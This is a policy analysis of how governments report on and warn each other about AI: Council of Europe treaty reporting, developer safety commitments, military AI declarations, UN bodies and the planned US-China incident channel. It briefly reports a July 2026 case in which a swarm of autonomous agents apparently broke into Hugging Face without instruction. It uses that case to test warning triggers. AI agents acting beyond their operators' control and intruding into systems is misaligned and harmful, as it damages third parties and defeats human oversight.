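Governments that join the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on AI, will have to report to each other on how they apply it to their public bodies. The convention has not entered into force, so international reporting on AI is still based mostly on political commitments. The best known of these call for information from developers, and those that apply to governments let them decide how much to publish.

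### Reports to the Conference of the Parties

Article 24 of the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each party to report within two years of becoming a party and "periodically" after that, but sets no interval for the later reports. Each report must describe what the party has done in both the public and private sectors. Article 24 does not require the reports to be published, so only the other parties are certain to see them.

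The Conference of the Parties, made up of the parties' representatives, decides the reporting format. It has 12 months from the convention's entry into force to adopt its rules of procedure by consensus. Under the Council of Europe's explanatory report, consensus means adoption without sustained objection or a formal vote. The rules could let a majority choose the format, but a government that wanted short, general reports could object to any rules that might let the others outvote it.

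How much the reports disclose will depend heavily on their format. If parties had to list the AI systems their agencies develop, with the name of each developer and a summary of the risk assessment, the reports would together form a rough catalogue of civilian state AI. If parties had to report only "measures taken", a government could simply list its laws. The convention's other duties make the shorter kind of report more likely. Most require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures, which, according to the explanatory report, can include administrative measures, non-binding guidance and rules that existed before the treaty.

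*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) traces this generality to a 2020 feasibility study. A framework convention is a treaty that sets broad principles and leaves much of the detail to each state. According to the study, this approach would avoid detailed obligations that might be premature and rigid rules that might obstruct innovation, and states would accept it more readily. Stoyanova argues that abstract obligations are not necessarily weaker, because the convention requires consistency with human rights law, which helps to fill in their content. This argument is reasonable for obligations about how a state must treat people, but human rights law offers much less guidance on what a government should report to other governments.

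The Conference can discuss the reports and make recommendations, which are not binding. It has no power to visit a laboratory or demand a document. Other Council of Europe conventions have stronger systems. Under the convention on violence against women, for example, a group of independent experts called GREVIO examines each state's report and can visit the country. The AI convention has no such group, although the Conference may propose ways to bring in expertise. If a party reports late or says very little, the others can negotiate with it or raise the matter in the Conference, but the convention gives them no way to take it to court.

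### What a report would reveal about a public laboratory

Switzerland signed the convention in March 2025. Its two federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed a language model called Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. The developers trained the larger version, which has 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, this took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Both institutes would count as public authorities under the convention, and because they have released Apertus, its design and development would in principle have to comply too.

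The table shows what other parties could expect to learn about such a laboratory from an Article 24 report, and what the convention would leave in domestic records.

| Information about the laboratory | Report to the other parties | Records within the country |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and policies that apply to it | Yes | Yes |
| The body that oversees it | Probably | Yes |
| How it assesses risks to human rights | In general terms | Yes, including the assessments |
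| Test results for a particular model | Only if the Conference's format asks for them | Probably, where the tests concern risks to rights |
| Parameters, training data and training compute | Only if the format asks for them | Partly, in technical documentation |
| Budget and staff | Only if the format asks for them | The convention does not require it |

The gap hardly matters for Apertus, because its developers published the model's weights, its training code and an account of its training data, which is far more than Article 24 would require. A more secretive laboratory could publish none of this, and its government could still file a complete report.

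Records kept within a country can be fairly detailed. Article 14 requires measures to ensure that developers or users document relevant information about systems that could significantly affect human rights, and give it to bodies authorised to see it. Where appropriate, people affected by a system should also receive enough information to contest a decision. Article 16 requires documentation of risks, impacts and the approach to managing them. According to the explanatory report, this documentation may include public reporting of harm, and testing may include giving independent auditors access to parts of a system.

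Article 26 also requires each party to set up or designate at least one body to oversee compliance. The body must work independently and impartially, and have enough power, expertise and money to do its job. A data protection authority could serve as this body. The explanatory report also allows oversight functions inside a government department, as long as they are sufficiently distant from the people they supervise.

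An overseer of this kind could ask a public laboratory for its risk assessments, but a foreign government could not. The only people who see the details may therefore work for the same state as the laboratory. The Article 24 report would still be of some use. If a party named as the overseer a unit in the ministry that funds the laboratory, the other parties could ask how that unit could be independent.

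Article 25 separately requires the parties to share relevant and useful information, "as appropriate", about AI that may have significant good or bad effects on human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This duty covers risks that arise in research and applies despite the convention's exemption for unreleased systems. If a public laboratory found that an unreleased model could identify anonymous asylum seekers from their writing style, its government would not normally have to describe the model in a periodic report, but it should consider warning the other parties about the finding.

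Article 25 sets no deadline, format or threshold for sharing information. Each government judges what is appropriate to share, and the others would struggle to show that it had withheld information they did not know existed.

Reporting may reveal less about laboratories run by regional governments, because the convention allows a federal state to enter a reservation for matters its constitution leaves to its provinces or states. Canada and the United States have signed the convention, and either could enter such a reservation if it ratified.

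### One ratification out of the five needed

No government has had to file a report yet. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification on 23 October 2026. The European Union ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the five.

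The EU's approach also leaves fewer countries to supply the remaining ratifications. In a June 2025 proposal, the European Commission argued that the EU had exclusive competence to conclude the convention and that only the EU should become a party, according to EU Monitor. The EU approved the convention in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (Council of the EU, 2026), and none of its 27 member states has signed separately. Of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU, 15 have signed. The most likely route to entry into force is ratification by at least three of those 15 and one more signatory, possibly a non-European state such as Japan.

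If the EU remains the only party for its territory, a single report would cover public laboratories in 27 countries. The Commission could describe the AI Act and the national authorities that enforce it without mentioning a single French or German laboratory. When the EU ratified, it declared, as Norway had before it, that it would apply the convention's principles to private actors. The EU said it would do this through the AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" but did not describe them. The remaining signatories had made no declaration, and they may wait until they ratify to make one.

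Even if the missing ratifications arrived soon, the first reports would be years away. The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so a fifth ratification on 15 January 2027 would bring it into force on 1 May 2027. The Conference would have until May 2028 to adopt its rules, and the first five parties would have until May 2029 to report. The EU's two-year reporting period has not started, although the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) calls the EU the convention's first party. In treaty law, a signatory that has ratified becomes a party only when the treaty is in force for it.

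Until the Conference exists, a Council of Europe steering committee, CDNET, is responsible for monitoring, supporting and promoting signatures and ratifications of the convention, according to CADE's *Council of Europe establishes new steering committee on emerging digital technologies*. At the committee's first meeting, in April 2026, Moldova, Canada and Israel described efforts to speed up ratification, as the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026) records. The Swiss government has said since February 2025 that it intends to ratify.

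CDNET is also expanding HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's voluntary method for assessing the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The planned additions include guidelines on government procurement and common templates for documentation. Governments could use the templates to describe their risk assessments comparably, but the committee has postponed the templates until the other parts are further along.

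Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) describes an analysis by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". It is a binding treaty in form, and signing it improves a government's reputation, but its institutions have not started work. Jimoh thinks a signature still matters, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a signatory must avoid acts that would defeat a treaty's object and purpose, even before it ratifies. That duty does not require anyone to report, but the explanatory report encourages the parties to invite signatories to share what they are doing, which would be a modest way to start once the convention has parties.

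### Developers that report for themselves

The political commitments need no ratification, and some have already led to published documents. They differ in who reports and in whether they cover national AI programmes.

| Commitment | Who reports | What | Is a state programme covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework | Developers that volunteer | Answers to a questionnaire on risk, security and governance | Only if a public-sector developer volunteers |
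| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Companies and institutes that signed | A safety framework and how they apply it | Only through a state-linked signatory |
| US-led declaration on military AI | States that endorsed it | "Appropriate information" on how they carry it out | Yes, if it is military |
| 2026 military AI summit document | States that endorsed it | National oversight arrangements, where security allows | Yes, if it is military |

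The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, as part of its Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD launched a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. In that version, a developer answers questions in seven areas, including how it evaluates risks, protects its models, responds to incidents and marks AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers but does not check that they are true. Twenty organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had answered by the time the OECD analysed the first round in September 2025.

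The code is open to public-sector organisations, so a body like Thailand's NSTDA could take part, but the G7 governments did not promise that their own laboratories would. One company in the first round, the Japanese telecommunications group NTT, is partly state-owned, because Japanese law requires the government to hold at least a third of its shares. NTT, which develops a language model called tsuzumi, described its own practices but not what the government asks of it as a shareholder.

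The G7 updated the framework in May 2026, alongside a meeting of its digital ministers (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). When the G7 leaders met in Évian the following month, their published texts did not mention the process. This could weaken the framework, since developers have little reason to answer a long questionnaire if governments seem to have lost interest in the result.

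The Seoul commitments are more specific. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, which South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to explain which severe risks the developer would look for, what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and what it would do if a model came close to that level.

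Signatories also promised to be open about how they carry out these plans. They may withhold information if disclosing it would increase risk, or if the commercial sensitivity outweighs the benefit to society. They are supposed to share more detailed information privately with trusted bodies, such as their home governments. This makes sense for a private company, whose government might otherwise know little about its work. But a state-owned developer's home government may also be its owner, so sharing information with that government may not inform anyone new.

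Two signatories, the Technology Innovation Institute and G42, are Abu Dhabi's state-linked developers. G42's chairman is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. A third signatory, the Chinese company Zhipu, has taken investment from funds owned by Chinese city governments.

G42 published its framework in February 2025, with thresholds for models that could help people create biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. In March 2025, METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed 12 companies that had published such policies, including G42 but not the institute or Zhipu. Eight of the 20 signatories were missing from the list, and most of those were private companies, so state ties do not explain the absences very well.

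The institute could argue that the commitments did not apply to its Falcon models. The commitments concern frontier AI, defined as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and Falcon was well behind the leaders by then. Still, the institute had promised to publish a framework by a fixed date, and it could have explained in two pages why it did not expect to reach the dangerous thresholds soon.

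G42's framework is a plan, so it mostly shows what the company intends to do. To judge whether the company follows it, outsiders would need test results for particular models and an account of any decision to delay or restrict one. The commitments include a general pledge of openness about implementation, but they do not require a report on each model or set a reporting schedule.

In September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a declaration that also addresses developers, and the European Commission and about 20 countries joined it, according to 72news.ru's *ЕК и 20 стран приняли декларацию о контроле над ИИ*. It calls on AI companies to create transparent safety mechanisms, including mandatory testing and independent evaluation. It also recommends that governments report incidents jointly and suggests that UN members consider an international institute to set standards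 and oversee AI. The United Arab Emirates joined, so a government with its own AI developers has now endorsed independent evaluation in principle. The declaration would be more useful if the Emirates said whether independent evaluation applies to the Technology Innovation Institute.

An older reporting duty falls on states themselves. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. The recommendation is not binding, but UNESCO's constitution requires members to report on what they have done about its recommendations, at times set by its General Conference. A member may report that it has done very little. Since the recommendation is about ethics policy, a report would probably resemble the one required by Article 24 of the Council of Europe convention, with far more about rules and responsible offices than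 about particular laboratories.

### Declarations on military AI

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, including France, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, but not China or Russia. The declaration covers state programmes directly, because the endorsing governments make promises about their own armed forces. These include legal reviews of military AI, senior officials' oversight of high-consequence uses, thorough testing, and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

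Endorsing states also agree to make their support public and release appropriate information about how they carry out these measures. The declaration does not define "appropriate", set a date or name anyone to receive the information. A ministry could probably meet this commitment with a web page confirming that it follows the declaration.

The declaration goes further on transparency within the armed forces. Defence personnel should be able to understand and audit the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation behind a military AI system. For France, this would let the relevant officers examine how AMIAD and its suppliers developed the command system Arcadia. The declaration gives France's allies no such right, although they might use Arcadia's output in a joint operation.

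Some governments have published their internal rules. The US Department of Defense has a public directive on autonomy in weapons, which it last revised shortly before the declaration, and the British Ministry of Defence published its policy on dependable AI in November 2024. These documents describe who must approve a system and what tests it must pass, but they do not list the systems that have gone through the process. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the American directive within 90 days, as Tanner and colleagues report. Other governments can compare versions of such a document to learn how the rules have changed, such as whether a system still needs senior approval.

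A separate series of summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM, began in the Netherlands in 2023. The final document of the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, encourages states to share information about their national oversight arrangements where this is consistent with national security. Only 35 of the 85 countries that attended endorsed it. China and the United States, which have the most advanced AI industries, did not, so the document places no expectation on them. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed the outcome of the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024.

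The fall in support is a bad sign because the request was modest. A description of oversight arrangements might include the name of the responsible office, the stages of approval and the training that operators receive, but it would not reveal how a weapon performs or where a computing site is. The 35 countries that endorsed the document, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, could still exchange this information among themselves and work out a common format.

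The UN has also collected some information about military AI. In December 2024 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to seek states' views on the opportunities and challenges that military AI presents for international peace and security, and the Secretary-General included the replies in a report the following year. Replies were voluntary, and a government could answer at length without describing anything it had built.

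### What the UN Dialogue and Panel ask of states

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting where governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss policy, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts who assess the evidence. Both deal with civilian AI, and neither can require a government to report on its AI programme.

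The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions over the previous six months, in which governments could choose to describe their own policies. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, computing and institutions) first. Most other groups ranked safety first, and transparency also scored highly.

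CADE identifies capacity, human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation among the recurring themes in the co-chairs' summary. A state that wanted the Dialogue to discuss disclosure by governments could propose it for the second session, in New York in May 2027. That may be the last opportunity, since the General Assembly has so far provided for no later session.

The Panel works from existing research, so it depends on what governments and companies have made public or what outsiders have found out. Its first report puts the United States at roughly 75% and China at 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to Tanner and colleagues. The same shares appear in a 2025 study by Epoch AI, a research institute that compiled its data largely from public announcements and press reports. Epoch AI estimated that the data covered only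 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, and said that Chinese owners had become more secretive.

These figures are probably good enough to show that two countries dominate, but they are much weaker evidence about any one government's programme. They will understate the share of a state that trains models on an unannounced machine, and the Panel cannot require that state to correct the figure. The Panel could ask governments for better data, but any of them could decline.

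The Panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, also chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise its evidence. The Panel can therefore point out that data on state computing is poor, but it is unlikely to propose a treaty to improve that data. It plans a brief on how well different governance instruments work, which could compare voluntary reporting with binding duties.

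### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body, in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the organisation as independent and says it will promote international cooperation and global governance. Its headquarters are in Shanghai. The founding members include Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela.

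If the new organisation required its members to report on their national AI programmes, the requirement would cover states that the other agreements do not. China and Russia have not signed the Council of Europe convention or endorsed the US-led declaration on military AI.

It is unclear whether the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization requires members to disclose anything. Neither the Chinese ministry's account nor Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) mentions such a duty, but both summarise the agreement's aims without reproducing its articles, so it may still contain a reporting clause. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists wider access to AI and the promotion of safe, ethical AI among its objectives, either of which the organization could pursue with or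 without reports from its members.

The founding agreements of international organisations often require members to provide information. OECD members agree to keep each other informed and to give the organisation the information it needs for its tasks. A similar clause would let the new organisation's staff ask China about its public computing centres, although China could dispute whether they needed the answer. The constitution of the World Health Organization requires each member to report every year on what it has done to improve its people's health. A clause based on this one would produce regular reports, but each government would still choose which of its laboratories to mention.

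## Incident warnings between governments

If an AI system from one country starts breaking into hospital computers in another, the second government needs to know within hours, so periodic reports are of little use. States already promise to warn each other about nuclear accidents and missile tests. In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they have published very little about how it will work.

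### What a duty to warn contains

Governments that agree to warn each other have to decide what triggers a warning, how soon it is due, what it contains, who receives it and what happens next.

The trigger for a warning is usually the hardest part to write. If it is as broad as "any AI incident", the receiving office will get hundreds of messages about faulty chatbots and may miss the one that matters. If it is narrow, it may leave out accidents that other governments need to hear about. Negotiators also have to choose between requiring a warning only after harm occurs, which is easier to establish, and requiring one when harm is likely, which gives other governments more time.

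A deadline for warning other governments needs a defined starting point, because a developer may learn of an incident before its government does. A 2025 California law gave developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state office, or 24 hours if someone was at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025 gave network operators one to four hours to report serious cybersecurity incidents. If a government relied on the 15-day rule, its warning could come about two weeks after the developer learned of the incident, even if the government passed on the news immediately.

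A warning can be short. The recipient needs to know what happened, whether it is still going on and how to protect itself, but seldom needs to know what the system was for or how it works. Secretive governments therefore find warnings easier to accept than standing declarations of their facilities.

The warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. In January 1995 a research rocket took off from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be a missile from a submarine. President Yeltsin had his nuclear briefcase open before the rocket fell into the sea.

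First reports of an accident are often wrong, so a good agreement requires updates and answers to questions as well.

### The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after radiation had set off alarms at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden. Governments negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident within months, and it entered into force that October. It now has about 130 parties.

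The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to warn others about an accident that releases radioactive material, or is likely to, if enough of it may cross a border to be significant for another state's radiological safety. The state must give this warning without waiting for the material to cross the border. Article 1 lists the facilities and activities covered, including reactors, fuel plants, waste sites and the transport of nuclear fuel. The convention gives no figure for how much radiation is significant, so the state where the accident happened makes that judgment.

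Article 1 covers the facilities and activities of the state and of any person or company under its jurisdiction or control. A state therefore has the same duty for a ministry's research reactor as for a private power station. An AI agreement with the same wording would cover Humain, the Technology Innovation Institute and OpenAI alike.

The state must "forthwith" give the nature, time and, where appropriate, exact location of the accident. It must then promptly supply whatever information it has that would help others limit the harm:

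- the facility involved, the assumed cause and the likely course of the accident;
- the type and quantity of material released, as far as practicable;
- weather conditions and the results of radiation monitoring;
- the protective measures it has taken or plans to take.

The notifying state must update this information until the emergency ends and, as far as is practicable, answer questions from affected states. They may freely use what they receive, unless the sender gave it in confidence. That exception probably makes governments more candid in the first few hours, when they may be passing on guesses.

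The warning goes to the states that may be affected and to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which passes it on to its members. Each party names a contact point that must be available at all times, and the IAEA runs exercises to test whether the contact points respond.

The convention's binding duty to notify covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", including the reactor in a naval submarine, but it does not cover nuclear weapons. Article 3 lets states give notice of other accidents if they wish. China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States all stated, as a political commitment, that they would do so for accidents involving nuclear weapons.

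Negotiators could try the same division for military AI, but it would be harder to apply. A warhead is easy to tell apart from a reactor, whereas an army might use the same language model both to summarise emails and to help choose targets. If that model malfunctioned, the government could describe it by whichever use suited it.

The convention has not always produced a warning. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106. A large group of scientists led by Olivier Masson and Georg Steinhauser concluded in 2019 that it had probably come from the Mayak nuclear complex in Russia. Russia denied an accident there, and no state gave notice of one. The concentrations over Europe were too low to endanger health, so Russia could also have argued that it had no duty to warn. Disputes under the convention can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice,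 but parties may opt out, and China, the Soviet Union and the United States did.

Even so, the Europeans knew that something had happened and roughly where. A government has some reason to admit an accident early if its neighbours will find out anyway. An AI accident may leave no evidence of which country it started in, so a government that keeps quiet has a better chance of avoiding detection.

### Advance notice of missile launches

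The United States and the Soviet Union had a different concern, that one side would mistake the other's missile test for an attack. Their 1988 agreement requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. The notice remains valid for four days, so a short delay does not require a new one.

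The required detail is carefully limited to little more than the other side needs to recognise the launch when its satellites and radars detect it. For a launch from a submarine, the notice only has to name a sea or bay, or a quarter of an ocean, which does not reveal the submarine's position. The launching side also decides how large an impact area to announce, and it does not have to explain what it is testing.

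The messages travel over a dedicated link between the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in Washington and Moscow that the two governments agreed to create in 1987. The arrangement has survived very poor relations. When Russia suspended the New START nuclear arms treaty in 2023, it said it would keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement.

This approach suits planned events in a state's own programme. For example, a defence ministry that was about to test hacking agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) on the public internet could give the dates and the network addresses the agents would use. If an agent strayed into a foreign network, the network's owners would have less reason to think they were under attack. The ministry would not have to reveal the AI model or its abilities. It would not announce a real espionage operation, just as the 1988 agreement would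 not stop a surprise attack.

Advance notice of missile launches works partly because each side can detect the other's launches and would notice an unannounced one. Governments have no comparable way to monitor each other's AI tests.

### How China and the United States agreed on a channel

US and Chinese officials held one meeting on AI under President Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. President Trump and President Xi discussed AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026, but accounts of the outcome differ. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* describes an agreement to launch talks between the governments, while The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that the leaders discussed the idea without formalising it.

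US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng held the talks in New York on the weekend of 20 September. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to AP's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). He also said the two leading AI powers should move "from opaque to more transparency". *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next day that the talks had not covered chip export controls and that Beijing had not said whether it would accept the proposal.

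The New York meeting came at an awkward time, after three US agencies on 8 September accused six Chinese companies of copying the outputs of American models to train their own. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation groundless. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told The Straits Times that the meeting was a success because both sides had agreed to keep talking, and that substance would come only after they had built trust.

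Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments announced the channel when he left. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. It also quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, who saw the focus on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make the relationship more durable.

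Bessent described the plan again on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. The two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. They were also setting up a direct channel for promptly alerting each other to serious incidents involving their own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarises the prepared text. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), a report on the speech from China's state news agency, mentions the dialogue but not the channel.

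The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the countries should strengthen communication and coordination on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. The report mentions neither the incident channel nor the AI dialogue that was due to meet that month. The US government had not published its own account by the following day, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

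The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December. That would be an obvious occasion to announce how the channel will work, although trade and chips may take up most of their time.

### Comparing the two governments' texts

The American and Chinese governments each published their own list of outcomes in September instead of a joint statement, as HK01's *中美成果清單比較* notes in comparing the two lists. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list in English.

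| Point | White House fact sheet | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| The talks | The countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of an AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| The channel | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No such agreement |
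| Military crisis communication | Not included | The two militaries will conclude a memorandum as soon as possible |

The difference in terminology probably matters less than it seems to. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and wants "super intelligence" to replace "artificial intelligence" in all US documents, so the American text most likely refers to the same technology. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but did not adopt it, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Still, many researchers use "superintelligence" for systems that far exceed human abilities, so an official who wanted to avoid sending a warning could argue that an ordinary model had caused the incident and that the channel did not apply.

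In New York, Bessent proposed a notification mechanism, which suggests that certain events would require a message. Six days later, both governments instead announced a "communication channel", which either side may use but neither has promised to use. Bessent's November speech described what each country would be able to do, without committing either to do it. On the public record, then, the two governments have agreed to create a means of warning each other, but not a duty to warn. The arrangement is a political commitment, and even a refusal to use the channel would be hard to call a breach.

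The Chinese reference to a military memorandum raises the question of which line the governments would use to report a military AI accident. The AI channel came out of trade negotiations, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places the September exchanges within the economic and trade consultations. Neither published text excludes military programmes or state-owned developers, but neither expressly covers them, whereas the nuclear convention expressly covers a state's own facilities.

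### What the governments have left undefined

Neither the US nor China has published a threshold for sending a warning. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not indicate who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Fakti.bg's *US, China set up AI incident hotline* notes that the channel's format is also unspecified.

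Bessent has said that future discussions could cover protocols for responding to AI agents that nobody can control and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China* reports that he also said China had not realised how powerful its open-source models were.

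Open models make the phrase "its models" difficult to apply. Suppose a criminal group in another country downloads a Chinese model, removes its safeguards and attacks American banks with it. China might know nothing about the attack until the United States complained. A duty to warn that was triggered by a model's origin would therefore fall on the government with less information.

The two governments may also disagree about what counts as an incident. According to The News International, China's spy chief has warned that AI could threaten political and ideological stability. Chinese officials might therefore want a warning if an American chatbot spread banned political material in China, while American officials would regard the material as ordinary speech.

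Staffing would decide whether the channel worked at night or during a crisis. Scott Bessent runs a finance ministry and He Lifeng is responsible for economic policy, so both would have to rely on cyber and AI specialists elsewhere in government. The channel would also depend on officials being willing to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

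Governments are less likely to send warnings that could be used against them. If China reported that a state-backed laboratory had lost control of a model, American officials might cite the warning as a reason for tighter chip controls. The United States had tightened its restrictions only days before the Shenzhen meeting. The governments could reduce this fear by adopting a confidentiality rule like the one in the nuclear convention and by agreeing that a warning is not an admission of fault, but they have published neither commitment.

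The Straits Times also reports doubts about holding the talks without private companies. The US government would depend on private laboratories to tell it about incidents quickly. China has more direct influence over its companies, but local officials or managers may still hide bad news from Beijing.

### Would the Hugging Face intrusion have required a warning?

According to The Straits Times, a swarm of 700 autonomous OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, an American platform where developers worldwide share models and data, in July 2026, before the channel existed. The table applies several possible triggers to that case. The damage trigger uses the $1 billion figure from California's definition of a catastrophic AI risk.

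| Trigger | Would the United States have had to warn China? |
|---|---|
| Possible significant harm in another country, as in the nuclear convention | Probably, until investigators could rule out changes to files that people abroad download |
| Possible effect on national security, as in Bessent's September proposal | Only if US officials judged that the intrusion had such an effect |
| A serious incident involving a country's own models, as in his November speech | Probably, if private companies' models count as the country's own |
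| Agents acting outside their operator's control | Yes, if nobody had told them to break in |
| Many deaths, or damage above $1 billion | Probably not |
| A planned event, as with missile launches | Not for the intrusion itself, unless someone had planned it |

The harm-based trigger works reasonably well here. Chinese companies such as Alibaba publish models on Hugging Face, and an intruder who could alter files there might affect users in dozens of countries. But the same trigger would also have required the United States to warn France, India and many others, which it could not do through a channel between two governments. The nuclear convention solves this problem by having governments send warnings through the IAEA, but no organisation has that role for AI.

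A national-security trigger gives the government much more discretion. Given the same facts, one careful official could conclude that the break-in was only a dispute between two American companies, and another that 700 agents working together against a major platform showed a capability that should worry every government.

Loss of control is the most useful trigger for warnings about this kind of incident, because it does not depend on how much damage the agents did. To confirm it, however, the developer has to establish what it had instructed the agents to do, which may take days of reading logs. An agreement could therefore require a brief first message when the developer suspects a loss of control and a fuller one after confirming it.

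A purely numerical threshold would miss the case, since a break-in at a software platform rarely causes losses on that scale. Advance notice would not have helped much either. Companies now run several hundred agents at once so routinely that if OpenAI had told the government it was about to do so, the notice would have attracted little interest.

This intrusion became public anyway. An official warning would have helped China only if it had come earlier or had included technical details that defenders could use, such as the agents' methods and the network addresses they worked from.

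If the agents had belonged to a military laboratory, a warning would have been more valuable but less likely. A foreign government that found a rival army's agents in its networks would assume an attack. A quick message saying that an exercise had gone wrong could prevent retaliation, which is the purpose of missile notices. But the message would confirm that the army was developing such agents, and the recipient might not believe that the incident was an accident. An agreement that covered only private developers would leave out the incidents most likely to cause a military crisis.

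### Telling an ally about weaknesses in cryptography

Governments can warn their allies of a danger without having a general duty to do so. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that the United States briefed Britain, whose cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

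None of the triggers Bessent described clearly covers this case. The models had done what their developers wanted and nobody had suffered harm, so "incident" does not describe it well. A duty to warn about discoveries would need its own trigger, such as a finding that could defeat security measures in other countries.

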